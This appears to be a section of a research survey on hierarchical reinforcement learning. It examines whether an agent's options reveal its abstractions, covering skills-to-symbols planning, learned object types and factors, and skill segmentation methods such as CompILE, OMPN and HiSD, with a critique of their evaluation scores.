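If an agent has a skill for opening doors, it seems natural to conclude that the agent distinguishes open doors from closed ones. More generally, an agent's skills might reveal its learned abstractions, the groupings of states or actions that it treats as equivalent for some purpose. The argument goes like this:

1. An option can start in some states but not in others, and it leads to some outcomes but not others. It therefore separates some states and ignores the differences between the rest.
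2. To plan with a set of options, a planner must keep track of every difference that decides whether the next option can start. The options therefore fix the distinctions the planner needs.
3. The distinctions needed to plan with an agent's options are the ones that matter to the agent.

The claim about single options follows from the definition of an option, and the claim about planning has a proof, but the claim about what matters to the agent is much harder to defend.

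### What a planner needs to know

The proof comes from Konidaris, Kaelbling and Lozano-Perez (2018), in *From Skills to Symbols*. They ask when an agent can be certain of completing a sequence of options without getting stuck. Suppose the agent is somewhere in a set of states $Z$ and plans to run option $o_1$ and then $o_2$. It can be sure of starting $o_1$ only if every state in $Z$ belongs to that option's initiation set, $I_1$. Let $Z_1$ be the set of states in which $o_1$ might leave the agent, known as the image of $Z$. The plan is certain to work exactly when

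$$Z \subseteq I_1 \quad \text{and} \quad Z_1 \subseteq I_2.$$

Each option in a longer plan adds one such test. The researchers treat a goal as a final option that can start only in the goal states, so it adds one more test of the same kind.

A planner that can represent every initiation set and work out every image can therefore check any plan. Konidaris and colleagues argue that both abilities are also necessary, because a plan works exactly when it passes these checks. They use the word "symbol" for the name of a set of states, such as "the door is open". Once the planner has the right symbols and rules for how options change them, it no longer needs the sensor readings behind them.

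Working out images is impractical if every starting state leads to its own unrelated outcome, so the method needs options with regular outcomes. A subgoal option ends in the same set of states wherever it starts. This condition is too strict for a robot in a room full of objects, since opening a drawer does not put every cup in a fixed place. An abstract subgoal option drives some state variables, called its mask, to target values and leaves the others unchanged. Andersen, Vrancx and Bou-Ammar (2018), in *Learning High-level Representations from Demonstrations*, give the example of moving a robot's arm to a target position, which does not change the robot's location.

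To find the image of an abstract subgoal option, the planner discards what it knew about the variables in the mask and adds what the option guarantees:

$$\text{Image}(Z, o) = \text{Project}(Z, \text{mask}(o)) \cap \text{Effect}(o).$$

Here $\text{Project}$ removes every restriction on the masked variables, and $\text{Effect}(o)$ is the set of states in which the option can end.

Some options need splitting before they fit this pattern. "Walk through the door you are facing" leads to a different room for each door, so Konidaris and colleagues would treat it as several options, one per door. An option can still fit if its outcome varies slightly. For example, a hand may stop slightly to the left or right of a button, depending on where it came from, but the planner can ignore the difference if the hand can press the button either way.

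### A key, a door and a box

A robot might be in a room with a key on a hook, a closed door and a box. Its goal is to get the box onto a mat in the next room. The state has five variables: the robot's position $r$, the key's place $k$ (on the hook or in the gripper), the door's angle $d$, the box's position $b$ and the box's colour $c$. The robot has three options.

| Option | Initiation set | Mask | Effect |
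|---|---|---|---|
| Get-key | Key on the hook | $r, k$ | Robot at the hook, key in the gripper |
| Open-door | Key in the gripper and door closed | $r, d$ | Robot in the doorway, door open |
| Push-box | Door open | $r, b$ | Robot beside the mat, box on the mat |

At the start, the key is on the hook and the door is closed, so get-key can run. It moves the key to the gripper and leaves the door closed, because $d$ is not in its mask, so open-door can run next. Once the door is open, push-box can run, and it puts the box on the mat. A plan that began with open-door would fail the first test because the key would still be on the hook.

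The planner needed only three yes-or-no facts: whether the robot has the key, whether the door is open and whether the box is on the mat. The other facts drop out for different reasons:

- No option changes the box's colour, and no initiation set or goal depends on it. A room with a red box and the same room with a blue one are the same state to the planner.
- Every option changes the robot's position, but no initiation set depends on it, because each option does its own walking. The procedure in the paper would still create symbols for the places where the robot ends up, but deleting them would not change which plans reach the goal.
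- The door's exact angle makes no difference beyond whether the door counts as open or closed.

What the planner can ignore also depends on the goal. If the robot only had to open the door, the planner could also ignore the box's position. And if push-box could start only with a red box, the planner would need to track colour, even though no option could change it. So we can't find the distinctions an agent's skills depend on just by looking at what those skills change.

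Konidaris and colleagues use a similar example to show that a planner with options can ignore many details of the environment. A robot has to fetch a key and open a lock. It has options for approaching the key, approaching the lock, picking up the key and opening the lock. Four yes-or-no facts are enough for planning, whether the robot operates in a small grid, a much larger grid or the real world, because the options handle the extra complexity.

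### What the method finds in practice

The procedure also uses masks to group state variables into factors, putting two variables in the same factor if exactly the same options change them. These factors need not be objects. In the Playroom, a simulated room, an agent moves an eye, a hand and a marker among five objects. The researchers described the room with 33 features, most of them distances between one of these three effectors and an object. The procedure found six factors: one for all the eye's distances, one for the hand's, one for the marker's, and one each for the light, the music and a monkey's cry. The distances are grouped by effector because an option that moves the hand changes its distance to every object at once. A person might have grouped the features by object instead, putting everything about the ball together.

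In the Treasure Game, a platform game with nine state variables, only some factors corresponded to whole objects. The key's two coordinates formed one factor, and the gold's formed another. The player's horizontal and vertical positions were separate factors, because walking changes one and climbing a ladder changes the other.

The researchers derived the Playroom symbols from descriptions they wrote by hand. When they learned the descriptions from 5,000 examples instead, the results looked right but were unsuitable for planning. Pressing a button requires the hand to be within 0.05 units of it, and a small error in a learned boundary can make a workable plan appear infeasible. For learned symbols, they therefore replaced sets with probability distributions and calculated the chance that a plan would work. In the Treasure Game, the agent learned its symbols from 4,000 option executions. A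 standard planner then solved the game in under a fifth of a second, although the shortest solution takes 42 options, or about 3,800 single actions.

The researchers also tested the method on a real robot that moved a bottle between a cupboard and a cooler. They programmed its skills, and the robot learned symbols from 167 skill executions. Most of the symbols are easy to name, such as "the cupboard is open", but none represents the bottle being in the cupboard. Planning didn't require one, because a bottle that was in neither the cooler nor the gripper had to be in the cupboard. Anyone who read the symbols as a full list of what the robot could distinguish would wrongly conclude that it couldn't tell when the bottle was in the cupboard. They might also believe that driving to the cupboard could flip a light switch, because the learned model gave this about a 4% chance after a compression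 error in one recorded transition.

### Whether the agent uses the same distinctions

Konidaris and colleagues prove what a planner needs, which differs from what a skill's own controller represents. For example, the bottle robot's pick-up skill could start whenever a printed marker on the bottle was visible and within reach. The researchers had attached markers to the objects to simplify the programming. The robot learned its symbols without the markers, from depth images, its position and its joint angles. According to those symbols, picking up the bottle at the cupboard requires the cupboard to be open and the light inside it to be off. The skill's start condition checked neither, but both predicted when the skill could start, because a closed door hid the marker and the bright light washed it out.

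Anyone who reads the code of a hand-written skill can see how it differs from the symbols that describe the skill. A neural network's computation could differ from those symbols just as much, but checking this requires examining its activations, for example with the probes discussed in "Evidence from inside the network".

The network might depend on features that the symbols leave out. If the box in the earlier example was red throughout training, the push-box skill might rely on colour to locate it. The skill would then fail if the box were painted blue, so an accurate description of when the skill works would have to include colour. Researchers who estimated that description from the training data would leave colour out, because it never varied in that data.

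The network might also represent less. The proof assumes an agent that has to judge every possible plan from every possible start. An option-critic agent instead chooses options by their expected reward, so it needs to represent only the differences that affect reward in its own task.

Many methods let every skill start in every state, which creates a further problem. The agent can never get stuck, so a planner needs symbols only for goals, not for initiation sets. The skills that Hu and colleagues trained with DUSDi have something like masks, because each part of the code should affect one factor, but their initiation sets are uninformative. Researchers could instead define a skill's initiation set as the states from which it reliably produces a certain result. But they would have to choose the result and the success rate, so some of the distinctions would come from those choices rather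 than from the agent.

An agent's options show which differences between states affect what it can do next, which can help people predict whether a sequence of skills will work. However, this does not establish that the agent groups states by those differences internally.

### When researchers supply the objects

Inferring an agent's abstractions from its skills can also be circular. If researchers divide the state into a ball and a paddle, reward an agent for controlling each one, and then find a ball skill and a paddle skill, they have largely recovered their own division. Most object-centric methods start with a division supplied by researchers, as the table of supplied structure in the previous section shows. Rodriguez-Sanchez, Allen and Konidaris (2025) likewise note in *From Pixels to Factors* that methods that use factors for skill discovery need people to specify those factors first.

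In a simple example, Andersen and colleagues studied the first room of the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, using a hand-designed program to extract the player's position and whether the key was present. Their method identified these two factors, but the program extracted little else for it to find.

Training a network to detect the objects doesn't necessarily solve the problem. In *Efficient Exploration and Discriminative World Model Learning with an Object-Centric Abstraction*, GX-Chen, Marino and Fergus (2025) gave their agent a mapping from its observations to a set of items and their attributes. They also showed how to learn this mapping by supervised learning, but the correct answers in the training examples still specify what counts as an item.

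The circularity is only partial if some of the structure could have come out differently. Two lines of work let the data determine more of the structure. One learns which objects belong to the same type, and the other learns the state factors themselves.

#### Learning object types

James, Rosman and Konidaris (2022), in *Autonomous Learning of Object-Centric Abstractions for High-Level Planning*, group objects by what the agent's options do to them. Suppose there are two identical doors and a block, and the agent has one option, which opens doors. The method splits the option into two versions, one for each door. Each version opens its own door and leaves the other door and the block unchanged. The method therefore assigns the doors to one type and the block to another, and the planner can replace "door 1 is open" and "door 2 is open" with "door X is open".

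In a task with three stackable blocks, the method found two types of object, the hand and the blocks. It could then describe the task with 6 rules instead of 30.

The results of a crafting game are more informative because the learned types differ from the obvious ones. The agent had skills for walking to objects, picking them up, placing them and crafting new ones. After 20 episodes of random behaviour, the method did not recover types such as grass and iron. It found these six instead:

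- the agent itself;
- objects it could pick up and use for crafting;
- objects it could pick up but had not used for crafting;
- workshops;
- objects it could craft;
- the bridge, the only object it could place.

These types describe what the agent can do with objects, but they also depend on its experience. Used and unused materials became separate types only because some uses never occurred in the 20 episodes. The types can also be too coarse. The three workshops formed one type even though a bridge requires a particular workshop, so the planner also needed each workshop's identity.

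James and colleagues then tested the agent in Minecraft, where it received an image of each object instead of a list of features. Across five generated tasks, it needed to learn fewer new rules as it saw more tasks, which suggests that the types captured something reusable. But the agent received the objects already separated, along with skills such as opening or closing a door. The chest did not respond to that skill, so the agent could easily tell it apart from a door. The experiments show that an agent given a set of skills can learn which objects are alike, but those skills already distinguish some of the objects.

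#### Learning factors from pixels

Rodriguez-Sanchez and colleagues start earlier, with images that nobody has divided into objects. Their method, Action-Controllable Factorization (ACF), compares what happens after each action with what happens when the agent does nothing. In their example, a lamp has one switch for power and another for colour. The lamp might occasionally change by itself, but pressing the power switch makes a change in power much more likely and doesn't affect how the colour behaves. Comparing the effects of each switch with what happens when the agent does nothing therefore separates power from colour.

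The same idea works for images. Suppose that action $a$ affects only factor $j$. For two successive images $x$ and $x'$, with underlying states $s$ and $s'$,

$$\frac{p_a(x' \mid x)}{p_0(x' \mid x)} = \frac{p_a(s'_j \mid s)}{p_0(s'_j \mid s)},$$

where $p_a$ is the probability (strictly, the probability density) of what comes next after action $a$, and $p_0$ is the same after doing nothing. Every other factor behaves the same way under both actions, so it cancels out. ACF trains a network to tell actions apart using such ratios, which encourages it to give each controllable factor its own variable.

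The researchers prove that this recovers the true factors, up to their order and a reversible rescaling of each one, under certain conditions. Every factor must have an action that noticeably affects it, and each action may affect at most one variable in the learned representation. They conjecture, but do not prove, that training leads to such a representation.

ACF was tested on images from three small environments: a taxi that picks up passengers, a version of four rooms, and DoorKey, where the agent needs a key to open a door. For each pair of learned and true variables, a small network was trained to predict the true variable from the learned one. The predictions were scored with $R^2$, which is 1 for perfect prediction. After each true variable is matched to a learned one, the ideal scores are 1 for the matched pairs and close to 0 for the others.

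ACF consistently outperformed the comparison methods, but DoorKey remained difficult. Matched pairs averaged 0.565, and the strongest unmatched pairs averaged 0.250. The comparison with doing nothing may have contributed less than the theory suggests. Removing it from training lowered the matched score only to 0.508, a difference smaller than the variation between runs. Removing next-state prediction lowered the score to 0.199.

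One of ACF's failures in DoorKey was that it did not identify the door's vertical position, because the door stays in the same place throughout an episode and no action can move it. Yet the agent has to know where the door is to open it. This failure is relevant to interpreting skills because ACF looks for variables that belong in some action's mask and can miss variables that matter only for initiation sets.

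ACF partly answers the circularity objection by showing that an agent can recover some controllable factors without a list of objects. However, it uses single actions and learns no skills. A stronger test would train skills on the learned factors and check whether those skills still correspond to objects. Researchers could also give DUSDi strange factors, such as one containing the horizontal positions of two particles and another containing their vertical positions. If the agent learned to control these as easily as single particles, the object-specific skills in the original experiments would reflect how the researchers divided the state more than anything about the environment.

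### Learning options and abstractions together

Konidaris and colleagues assumed that the agent already had its options, but an abstraction can also help an agent find new ones. In *Constructing Abstraction Hierarchies Using a Skill-Symbol Loop*, Konidaris (2015) proposed a loop in which the agent learns skills, builds a representation for planning with them, and then looks for further skills in that more abstract version of the problem. New skills require a new representation, so a description of the agent's abstractions can become outdated whenever the agent learns a new skill.

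Later work filled in parts of this loop. *Learning High-Level Planning Symbols from Intrinsically Motivated Experience* (2019) applied the skills-to-symbols procedure to options that an agent had discovered itself. *Learning Neuro-Symbolic Skills for Bilevel Planning* (2022) went from symbols to skills instead. It trained skills to achieve effects that people had already named, such as the robot grasping a stick, so those skills match the symbols by design. The system in *Neuro-Symbolic Imitation Learning* (2025) learns both symbols and skills from raw demonstrations.

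*Autonomous Option Invention for Continual Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Nayyar and Srivastava, 2025) presents CHiRP, a system that builds an agent's abstraction from its learning errors. CHiRP begins by treating all states as equivalent, then splits a group of states when the agent's errors in estimating future reward vary widely within it. In a taxi task, the agent needs to know the taxi's position precisely when it is near the passenger before the pickup, and when it is near the destination afterwards. CHiRP ends one option and begins another where the distinctions the agent needs change greatly. In large versions of the task, it found four options: driving to the passenger, picking them up, driving to the destination and dropping them off.

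CHiRP provides unusually direct evidence about an agent's abstractions because each option's policy chooses actions based only on the group that a state belongs to. The agent must make the same choice in any two states in the same group, so it ignores the difference between them while that option runs. The researchers supplied the state variables, including the passenger's location and whether the passenger was in the taxi, but the agent learned when these variables mattered and how finely to divide their values.

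*Joint Learning of Hierarchical Neural Options and Abstract World Model* (Piriyakulkij, Lehrach and colleagues, 2026) presents the newest system, AgentOWL, which learns its options and a model of them at the same time. Each option has a goal, such as touching a particular object, and the abstract state is a list of which goals are currently met. The world model predicts which goals will be met when an option ends. A language model writes the short programs that make up the world model, and the agent learns their weights from experience. When no existing option is good enough to reach a new goal, the language model suggests another goal to achieve first.

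AgentOWL learned more skills from less data than the methods it was compared with in three Atari games and a simulated block-stacking task. Its abstraction is easy to read, mostly because the researchers' setup almost guaranteed an object-centric set of skills. The agent received objects instead of images, and in the Atari games the researchers chose the rooms, made touching each possible object in them a separate goal, and ordered the goals by difficulty.

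The world model also starts with a strong bias toward programs in which an option changes only its own goal. If the learned model includes no side effects for an option, the bias may be the reason, especially where the agent had little data. A learned side effect is better evidence, because the data had to outweigh the bias. The list of goals also leaves out some of the information the agent uses, since both its policies and its world model receive the full state. An enemy's position could change what the agent does or predicts without appearing in the abstract state.

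## Recovering skills from recorded trajectories

Researchers can usually look up which option or code a hierarchical agent is running. For a person playing a game, or an agent without explicit options, they may have only recordings. To recover skills from these trajectories, a method has to find where one skill ends and the next begins, and work out which segments, possibly from different recordings, belong to the same skill. A method can find the boundaries well but match the segments poorly.

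In *Learning Options from Demonstration using Skill Segmentation*, Cockcroft, Mawjee and colleagues (2020) recorded 5,000 paths that a trained agent took between random cells of the four-rooms grid. They divided the paths into segments with a Bayesian method that also infers the number of skills, and it found four. They discarded segments whose endpoints were rare, then used the remaining start and end states to estimate each skill's initiation set and termination condition. Every skill ended in or very near a doorway. The filter probably contributed to this, since many paths cross at doorways and few end in any particular corner. The initiation sets covered only the routes between doorways, whereas Sutton and colleagues' handmade options could start anywhere in a room.

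Larger problems are hard because they have so many possible segmentations. A trajectory of $T$ steps has $T-1$ places for a boundary, which gives $2^{T-1}$ segmentations, or about 8.8 trillion for 44 steps. *Language-guided Skill Learning with Temporal Variational Inference* (Fu, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) describes two bad solutions that methods often produce. One makes every step its own skill, which only reproduces the original actions, and the other makes the whole trajectory a single skill, which is useless for any new task.

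One method has a language model cut each trajectory into pieces of up to five actions, which a second network can then merge but not split. In one example, the language model cuts a 44-step household task into 13 pieces. The second network can keep or remove each of the 12 boundaries between them, so only 4,096 segmentations are possible. If the language model misses a boundary, the second network can't restore it, so the final skills partly reflect how a language model would divide the task.

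### Reconstructing the actions

Kipf, Li and colleagues (2018), in *CompILE*, look for the segmentation that best helps a network reproduce the demonstrator's actions. The method needs recordings of both states and actions, and works as follows:

1. A recurrent network reads the trajectory and predicts where the first segment ends.
2. It summarises that segment as a code $z$, which takes one of a fixed number of values.
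3. The program hides the segment, and the network repeats the process on what remains until it has produced $M$ segments.
4. A policy $\pi(a \mid s, z)$ receives each state along with its segment's code and predicts the demonstrator's action.
5. Training adjusts all the networks to make the recorded actions more probable.

If segment $i$ runs from step $b_{i-1}$ to the step before $b_i$, the model gives the actions, boundaries and codes together a probability of

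$$\prod_{i=1}^{M} p(b_i \mid b_{i-1})\,p(z_i) \prod_{t=b_{i-1}}^{b_i-1} \pi(a_t \mid s_t, z_i).$$

The term $p(b_i \mid b_{i-1})$ favours segments close to a chosen length $\lambda$, which discourages both of the bad solutions above. If $\lambda$ is 10, a ten-step segment has about 276 times the prior probability of a one-step segment. During training the boundaries are soft, meaning each step belongs partly to several segments, so the network can improve them gradually.

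These segments are not quite options. As *Bayesian Nonparametrics for Offline Skill Discovery* (2022) explains, CompILE draws a skill's duration when the skill starts, whereas whether an option stops depends on the state at each step. CompILE's choice of skill also doesn't depend on the state. To run the skills in a new environment, Kipf and colleagues had to train a separate network to predict when each skill ends without access to later steps.

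The CompILE paper first tested its model on recordings of a program that visited or picked up three objects in a row in a small grid world. The model reliably found the boundaries between pickups, even in recordings with five pickups instead of three. Visits were harder to score because the program sometimes walked over an object on its way to another, which made the correct boundary ambiguous. In a second test, a simulated arm touched coloured spheres in a set order. CompILE recovered the exact boundaries 62.0% of the time with three spheres and 41.7% with five. When the researchers supplied the correct codes during training, these figures rose to 99.5% and 98.4%. In every case, they told the model how many segments to find.

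The task list named types of object, but in the grid world the codes mostly stood for locations. This can happen because the training objective is to predict the demonstrator's next move. For that, the policy needs information about where the demonstrator is heading, and "go to the upper left" is as useful as "go to the tree" when the tree is in the upper left. A score based on boundaries would be the same for either set of codes, but if a person labelled a location code "go to the tree", the label would be wrong as soon as the tree moved.

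### A memory ordered by level

*Learning Task Decomposition with Ordered Memory Policy Network* (Lu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) introduces OMPN, a network that also learns to predict the demonstrator's actions but has no explicit codes or boundaries. Researchers read the boundaries from its memory, a stack of slots. The lowest slot should hold the current subtask, such as getting wood, and higher slots longer tasks, such as building a bridge.

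At each step, the network estimates a probability $f_i$ that the subtask in slot $i$ is complete. It then works out how far up the stack to go before choosing a new subtask. It should go to slot $i$ if everything below is complete and slot $i$ itself is not, so the weight on slot $i$ is

$$\hat{\pi}_i = (1 - f_i)\prod_{j<i} f_j,$$

which the network rescales so that the weights add up to 1. Slots above the chosen level keep their contents, while the network overwrites the chosen slot and those below it. Higher slots therefore change less often. With three slots, the calculation might look like this:

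| Moment | $f_1, f_2, f_3$ | Weights on slots 1, 2 and 3 | Average level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partway through getting wood | 0.1, 0.2, 0.1 | 90%, 8%, 2% | 1.1 |
| Just after getting wood | 0.9, 0.2, 0.1 | 10%, 73%, 16% | 2.1 |

A jump in the average level marks the end of a subtask. In tasks with distinct actions, the user specifies the number of subtasks, $K$, and the program places boundaries at the $K$ steps with the highest average level. Training also adds a "done" action at the end of each recording, which the network can predict only by marking every slot as complete. Without this action, the boundaries were much worse.

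Lu and colleagues compared OMPN with CompILE in Craft, a grid world about gathering and using materials, and Dial, in which a robot arm presses numbered keys. Alignment accuracy is the share of time steps assigned to the right subtask.

| Task | OMPN | CompILE |
|---|---|---|
| Craft, whole map visible | 93% | 86% |
| Craft, only nearby cells visible | 84% | 54% |
| Dial | 87% | 45% |

With the whole map visible, CompILE scored slightly higher, 97% against 95%, on a measure that counts boundaries misplaced by one step as correct. Its boundaries seem to have been in the right order but often one step off. Lu and colleagues therefore remarked that the true subtasks "can be ad hoc" and asked how anyone should decide whether a learned structure makes sense.

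Alignment accuracy also doesn't measure whether a method can match the same skill across recordings. For both methods, the researchers found the segment boundaries first and derived the alignment from them, so a segment counted as the second subtask because it came second. Neither method had to identify getting wood in one recording as the same skill as getting wood in another.

OMPN also found a level of hierarchy that the researchers had not labelled. In one Craft recording, the agent got wood, went to a toolshed, got grass and went to a workbench. The network grouped the first two subtasks together and the last two together. A person might well describe the recording the same way, as two rounds of fetching a material and taking it somewhere, but this grouping doesn't raise the score because the reference labels don't include that level.

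### Segmenting what the agent sees

*Unsupervised Hierarchical Skill Discovery* presents HiSD, which needs no record of the actions and so suits video where the player's key presses are unknown. HiSD first turns each frame into a list of numbers. For Craftax, these are the 650 components that capture most of the variation between images, and for Minecraft they come from MineCLIP, a network that other researchers had trained on the game. HiSD then assigns every frame to one of $K$ skills, each represented by a prototype, a typical frame in the same numerical form.

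The assignment method comes from Xu and Gould (2024), in *Temporally Consistent Unbalanced Optimal Transport for Unsupervised Action Segmentation*, who developed it for videos of activities such as making breakfast. Optimal transport is the problem of moving quantities from sources to destinations at the lowest total cost. Here the sources are frames and the destinations are skills. The method finds the assignment $\Gamma$ that minimises

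$$\langle C, \Gamma \rangle + \alpha R(\Gamma) + \lambda D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\Gamma^\top \mathbf{1} \,\|\, q).$$

- $\langle C, \Gamma \rangle$ is the visual cost, which is low when frames resemble the prototypes of their skills.
- $R(\Gamma)$ is a penalty for assigning frames that are close together in time to different skills.
- The last term is a mild penalty for using some skills much more than others. It still lets a recording leave out a skill or repeat one.

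Suppose a frame in the middle of a wood-gathering stretch has a visual cost of 0.5 for wood and 0.4 for stone. On appearance alone, the method would label it stone. If the penalty for labelling it differently from neighbouring frames is more than 0.1, the method labels it wood instead, which removes the one-frame switch to stone. The same penalty can erase a real skill that lasts only a frame or two, such as crafting a tool.

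The assignments then serve as training labels for the prototypes and for the network that processes the frames, and the cycle repeats. Training also encourages skills to occur in a similar order, and at similar relative times, in every recording. Xu and Gould found that this preference improves the matching between videos. The HiSD researchers searched over weights for it between 0.001 and 0.3. HiSD doesn't need an ordered list of skills, but its training favours consistent orders.

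### Building a hierarchy with Sequitur

Once every frame has a skill number, HiSD collapses each run of identical numbers into one symbol. Ten frames of wood followed by three of crafting become two symbols. It joins all the recordings into one long sequence, with a marker between episodes, and applies Sequitur, a 1997 algorithm that Nevill-Manning and Witten, in *Identifying Hierarchical Structure in Sequences*, designed to find repeated phrases. Sequitur reads one symbol at a time and enforces two constraints:

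- No pair of neighbouring symbols may appear more than once in the grammar. If a pair repeats, Sequitur replaces it with a new symbol and writes a rule for that symbol.
- Every rule must be in use at least twice. If a rule has only one use left, Sequitur deletes it and puts its contents back.

In the first of two short example recordings, the agent gathers wood (w), builds a bench (b), makes a pickaxe (p) and mines stone (s). In the second, it stops after making the pickaxe. A slash marks the break between episodes, and no rule may contain it.

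| Symbols read so far | Grammar | Reason for the change |
|---|---|---|
| w b p s / w | Root → w b p s / w | No pair repeats |
| w b p s / w b | Root → A p s / A; A → w b | "w b" appears twice |
| w b p s / w b p | Root → B s / B; B → A p; A → w b | "A p" appears twice |
| w b p s / w b p | Root → B s / B; B → w b p | Only one use of A is left |

The first episode is now B followed by stone, and the second is just B. A person would probably call B "make a wooden pickaxe", but Sequitur found it only because the three symbols appeared together twice.

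Suppose the segmentation wrongly inserts a stone segment before the pickaxe in the second episode, giving w b s p. Only "w b" repeats, so the grammar becomes Root → A p s / A s p, with A → w b, and the pickaxe routine disappears. Sequitur matches only exact repeats, so one wrong segment can change the hierarchy. Each rule also produces exactly one sequence, so no single rule can cover gathering wood and stone in either order.

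Repeated phrases also do not always match the units people would choose. When Nevill-Manning and Witten ran Sequitur on the English text of the Bible, it recovered many words and phrases but split "beginning" into "begin" and "ning". They also note that several grammars for the same sequence can satisfy both constraints, a small example of underdetermination.

### How the scores work

Researchers often support claims about recovered skills with a picture. *Hierarchical Latent Action Model* (2026), for instance, shows a robot trajectory in which one segment is moving towards a bowl, the next is picking it up, and the next is carrying it to its destination and putting it down. The boundaries make sense, but each segment has its own colour and number, so the picture can't show whether the method would label a second pickup as the same skill.

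To measure this, researchers compare a segmentation with reference labels. HiSD's cluster numbers have no names, so a program first pairs each cluster with a label in whichever way gives the best match. The comparison of HiSD with earlier methods uses three scores:

- Frame accuracy is the share of frames with the correct label after this pairing.
- The F1 score counts segments, accepting a predicted segment if it overlaps a reference segment by more than half. It combines the share of predicted segments that are correct with the share of reference segments that the method found.
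- Mean overlap works label by label. It divides the number of frames that have both the label and its matched cluster by the number that have either, then averages over the labels.

Frame accuracy can overstate how well a method recovers skills when one skill dominates. If 80% of frames show wood gathering and the rest show stone gathering, labelling every frame as wood gives 80% accuracy. The mean overlap across the two skills is only 40%, because wood scores 80% and stone scores zero.

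All three scores also depend on whether the program pairs clusters with labels separately in each episode or once for the whole dataset. Consider two episodes, each with ten frames of wood and ten of stone:

| Episode | Cluster for the wood frames | Cluster for the stone frames |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 2 |
| Second | 2 | 1 |

If each episode has its own pairing, cluster 1 can mean wood in the first episode and stone in the second, so the accuracy is 100%. If both episodes share one pairing, cluster 1 must mean the same thing in both. Either choice gets all 20 frames right in one episode and all 20 wrong in the other, so the accuracy is 50%.

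Mean overlap falls further, to 33%. If cluster 1 means wood, 10 frames have both the label and the cluster, and 30 have at least one of them, so the overlap for wood is 10/30, and the same is true for stone. The HiSD paper's headline score averages the per-episode and global overlaps, which would give 67% here, even though nobody could use the cluster number to tell wood from stone in a new episode.

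Global matching is therefore the better test of whether a recovered skill keeps the same meaning across recordings. Per-episode matching mainly tests whether the method finds the boundaries between skills and recognises repeats within one recording.

### HiSD against CompILE and OMPN

The HiSD researchers generated 500 episodes for each of four Craftax tasks and one Minecraft task. A planning program produced the Craftax episodes. The Minecraft episodes came from a neural network that OpenAI had trained on video of people playing, and they include wandering and wasted actions. The three methods received very different amounts of help.

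| Method | Actions | True order of subtasks | Maximum number of skills | Other help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiSD | No | No | Yes | None |
| CompILE | Yes | Yes | Yes | Number of segments in each trajectory |
| OMPN | Yes | Yes | Yes | Depth of the hierarchy |

The next table gives per-episode and global overlap, averaged over five runs, with 95% confidence intervals. The two Minecraft rows use the same recordings with different sets of labels.

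| Task | HiSD | OMPN | CompILE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Craftax: wood and stone, twice each, any order | 63% ± 12 | 75% ± 12 | 76% ± 4 |
| Craftax: stone pickaxe, fixed order | 66% ± 15 | 30% ± 4 | 45% ± 18 |
| Craftax: stone pickaxe, varying order | 59% ± 2 | 27% ± 3 | 32% ± 7 |
| Craftax: mixed goals | 62% ± 10 | 49% ± 9 | 56% ± 8 |
| Minecraft: 44 labels | 31% ± 2 | 14% ± 6 | 6% ± 3 |
| Minecraft: 14 labels | 38% ± 5 | 14% ± 6 | 6% ± 1 |

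The earlier methods did better than HiSD on the simplest task, which has only two skills. Knowing the true order probably helped them a lot, because it reveals whether each segment is wood or stone. HiSD had the highest average on every other task. Its lead is clearest on the pickaxe task with a varying order, while on the mixed goals its interval overlaps heavily with CompILE's.

In Minecraft, HiSD leads by a wide margin, but the comparison is less even. The other two methods need a list of distinct actions, so the researchers treated every combination of keys and mouse movements in the recordings as a separate action, 2,385 in all. They also set those methods' training settings by hand, because an automatic search like HiSD's would have taken too much computing power.

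HiSD's score of 31% with 44 labels combines a per-episode overlap of 49% with a global overlap of 12%. Its clusters often fit the reference labels fairly well within a single recording, but the same cluster rarely had the same label across recordings, so anyone who named the clusters after watching one episode would often misdescribe the next. OMPN had higher per-episode frame accuracy than HiSD (54% against 38%), but HiSD was slightly ahead when the labels had to hold across all episodes.

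The hierarchies varied even more than the segments. The researchers counted the different trees each method produced in its best run. For comparison, they also ran Sequitur on the reference labels.

| Task | Reference labels | HiSD | OMPN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Craftax: wood and stone, any order | 9 | 9 | 499 |
| Craftax: stone pickaxe, fixed order | 1 | 36 | 500 |
| Craftax: stone pickaxe, varying order | 7 | 47 | 500 |
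| Craftax: mixed goals | 5 | 13 | 391 |
| Minecraft: 44 labels | 293 | 500 | 500 |
| Minecraft: 14 labels | 151 | 500 | 500 |

HiSD's hierarchies were much more consistent than OMPN's in Craftax. However, HiSD's trees can differ from the reference trees even when there are equally many of them. On the wood-and-stone task, HiSD's nine trees averaged 4.7 nodes, while the reference trees averaged 6.0. In the pickaxe task with a fixed order, the demonstrator always used the same order, so the alternative orders in HiSD's deeper tree probably come from segmentation errors. The paper instead describes this tree as more informative than the flat reference tree because it reveals those alternatives.

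In Minecraft with 44 labels, HiSD produced a different tree for each of the 500 episodes. Some of this variety was real, since the reference labels also produced 293 different trees. But HiSD's trees averaged 283 nodes, too many to summarize the task of getting two blocks of stone. The reference trees averaged 23, which suggests that HiSD often switched skills where the reference labels did not.

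### Where the reference labels come from

The researchers labeled the skills in these recordings with programs rather than by hand, using changes in the player's inventory and logs of interactions such as breaking a block. Each kind of event, such as gathering a resource, crafting an item or placing a block, counts as a skill. The researchers acknowledge that these reference labels are not universal truths. The scores therefore measure how well a segmentation agrees with the researchers' list of events.

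The two versions of the Minecraft labels show how much the overlap score depends on the choice of labels. The 44-label version treats cutting down an oak and cutting down a birch as different skills, while the 14-label version merges them, along with other similar pairs. Suppose a method puts ten frames of each kind of tree in one cluster. With separate labels, the cluster can match only one of them, with an overlap of 10/20, and the other label scores zero, so the mean overlap is 25%. With a single label for logs, it is 100%. HiSD's global overlap on the real recordings rose from 12% to 33% with the shorter list. The agent's behaviour was identical, but the researchers retrained HiSD with new settings, so the list may not account for the whole increase.

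Inventory events also give little information about when a skill began. A log entering the inventory marks the end of gathering wood, but the agent may have decided to gather it many steps earlier. The pickaxe tasks in Craftax have five labels and none is for walking, so every step of a walk has to be assigned to one of the five events. If the reference label for wood covers seven frames of walking and three of chopping, a method that treats walking as a separate skill can reach an overlap of at most 70% on that stretch, even though many people would consider its description just as good.

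The list of reference labels affects HiSD's output as well as its score, because the researchers set $K$, the number of skills, to the number of labels. In a test with one run per setting, the average overlap on the fixed-order pickaxe task was 78% with the correct five skills, 47% with six and 76% with seven. The drop at six may be an accident of that run, but the overlap also fell on the wood-and-stone task, from 72% with two skills to 40% with three. The researchers describe HiSD as fairly robust to overestimating $K$.

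### Turning segments into options

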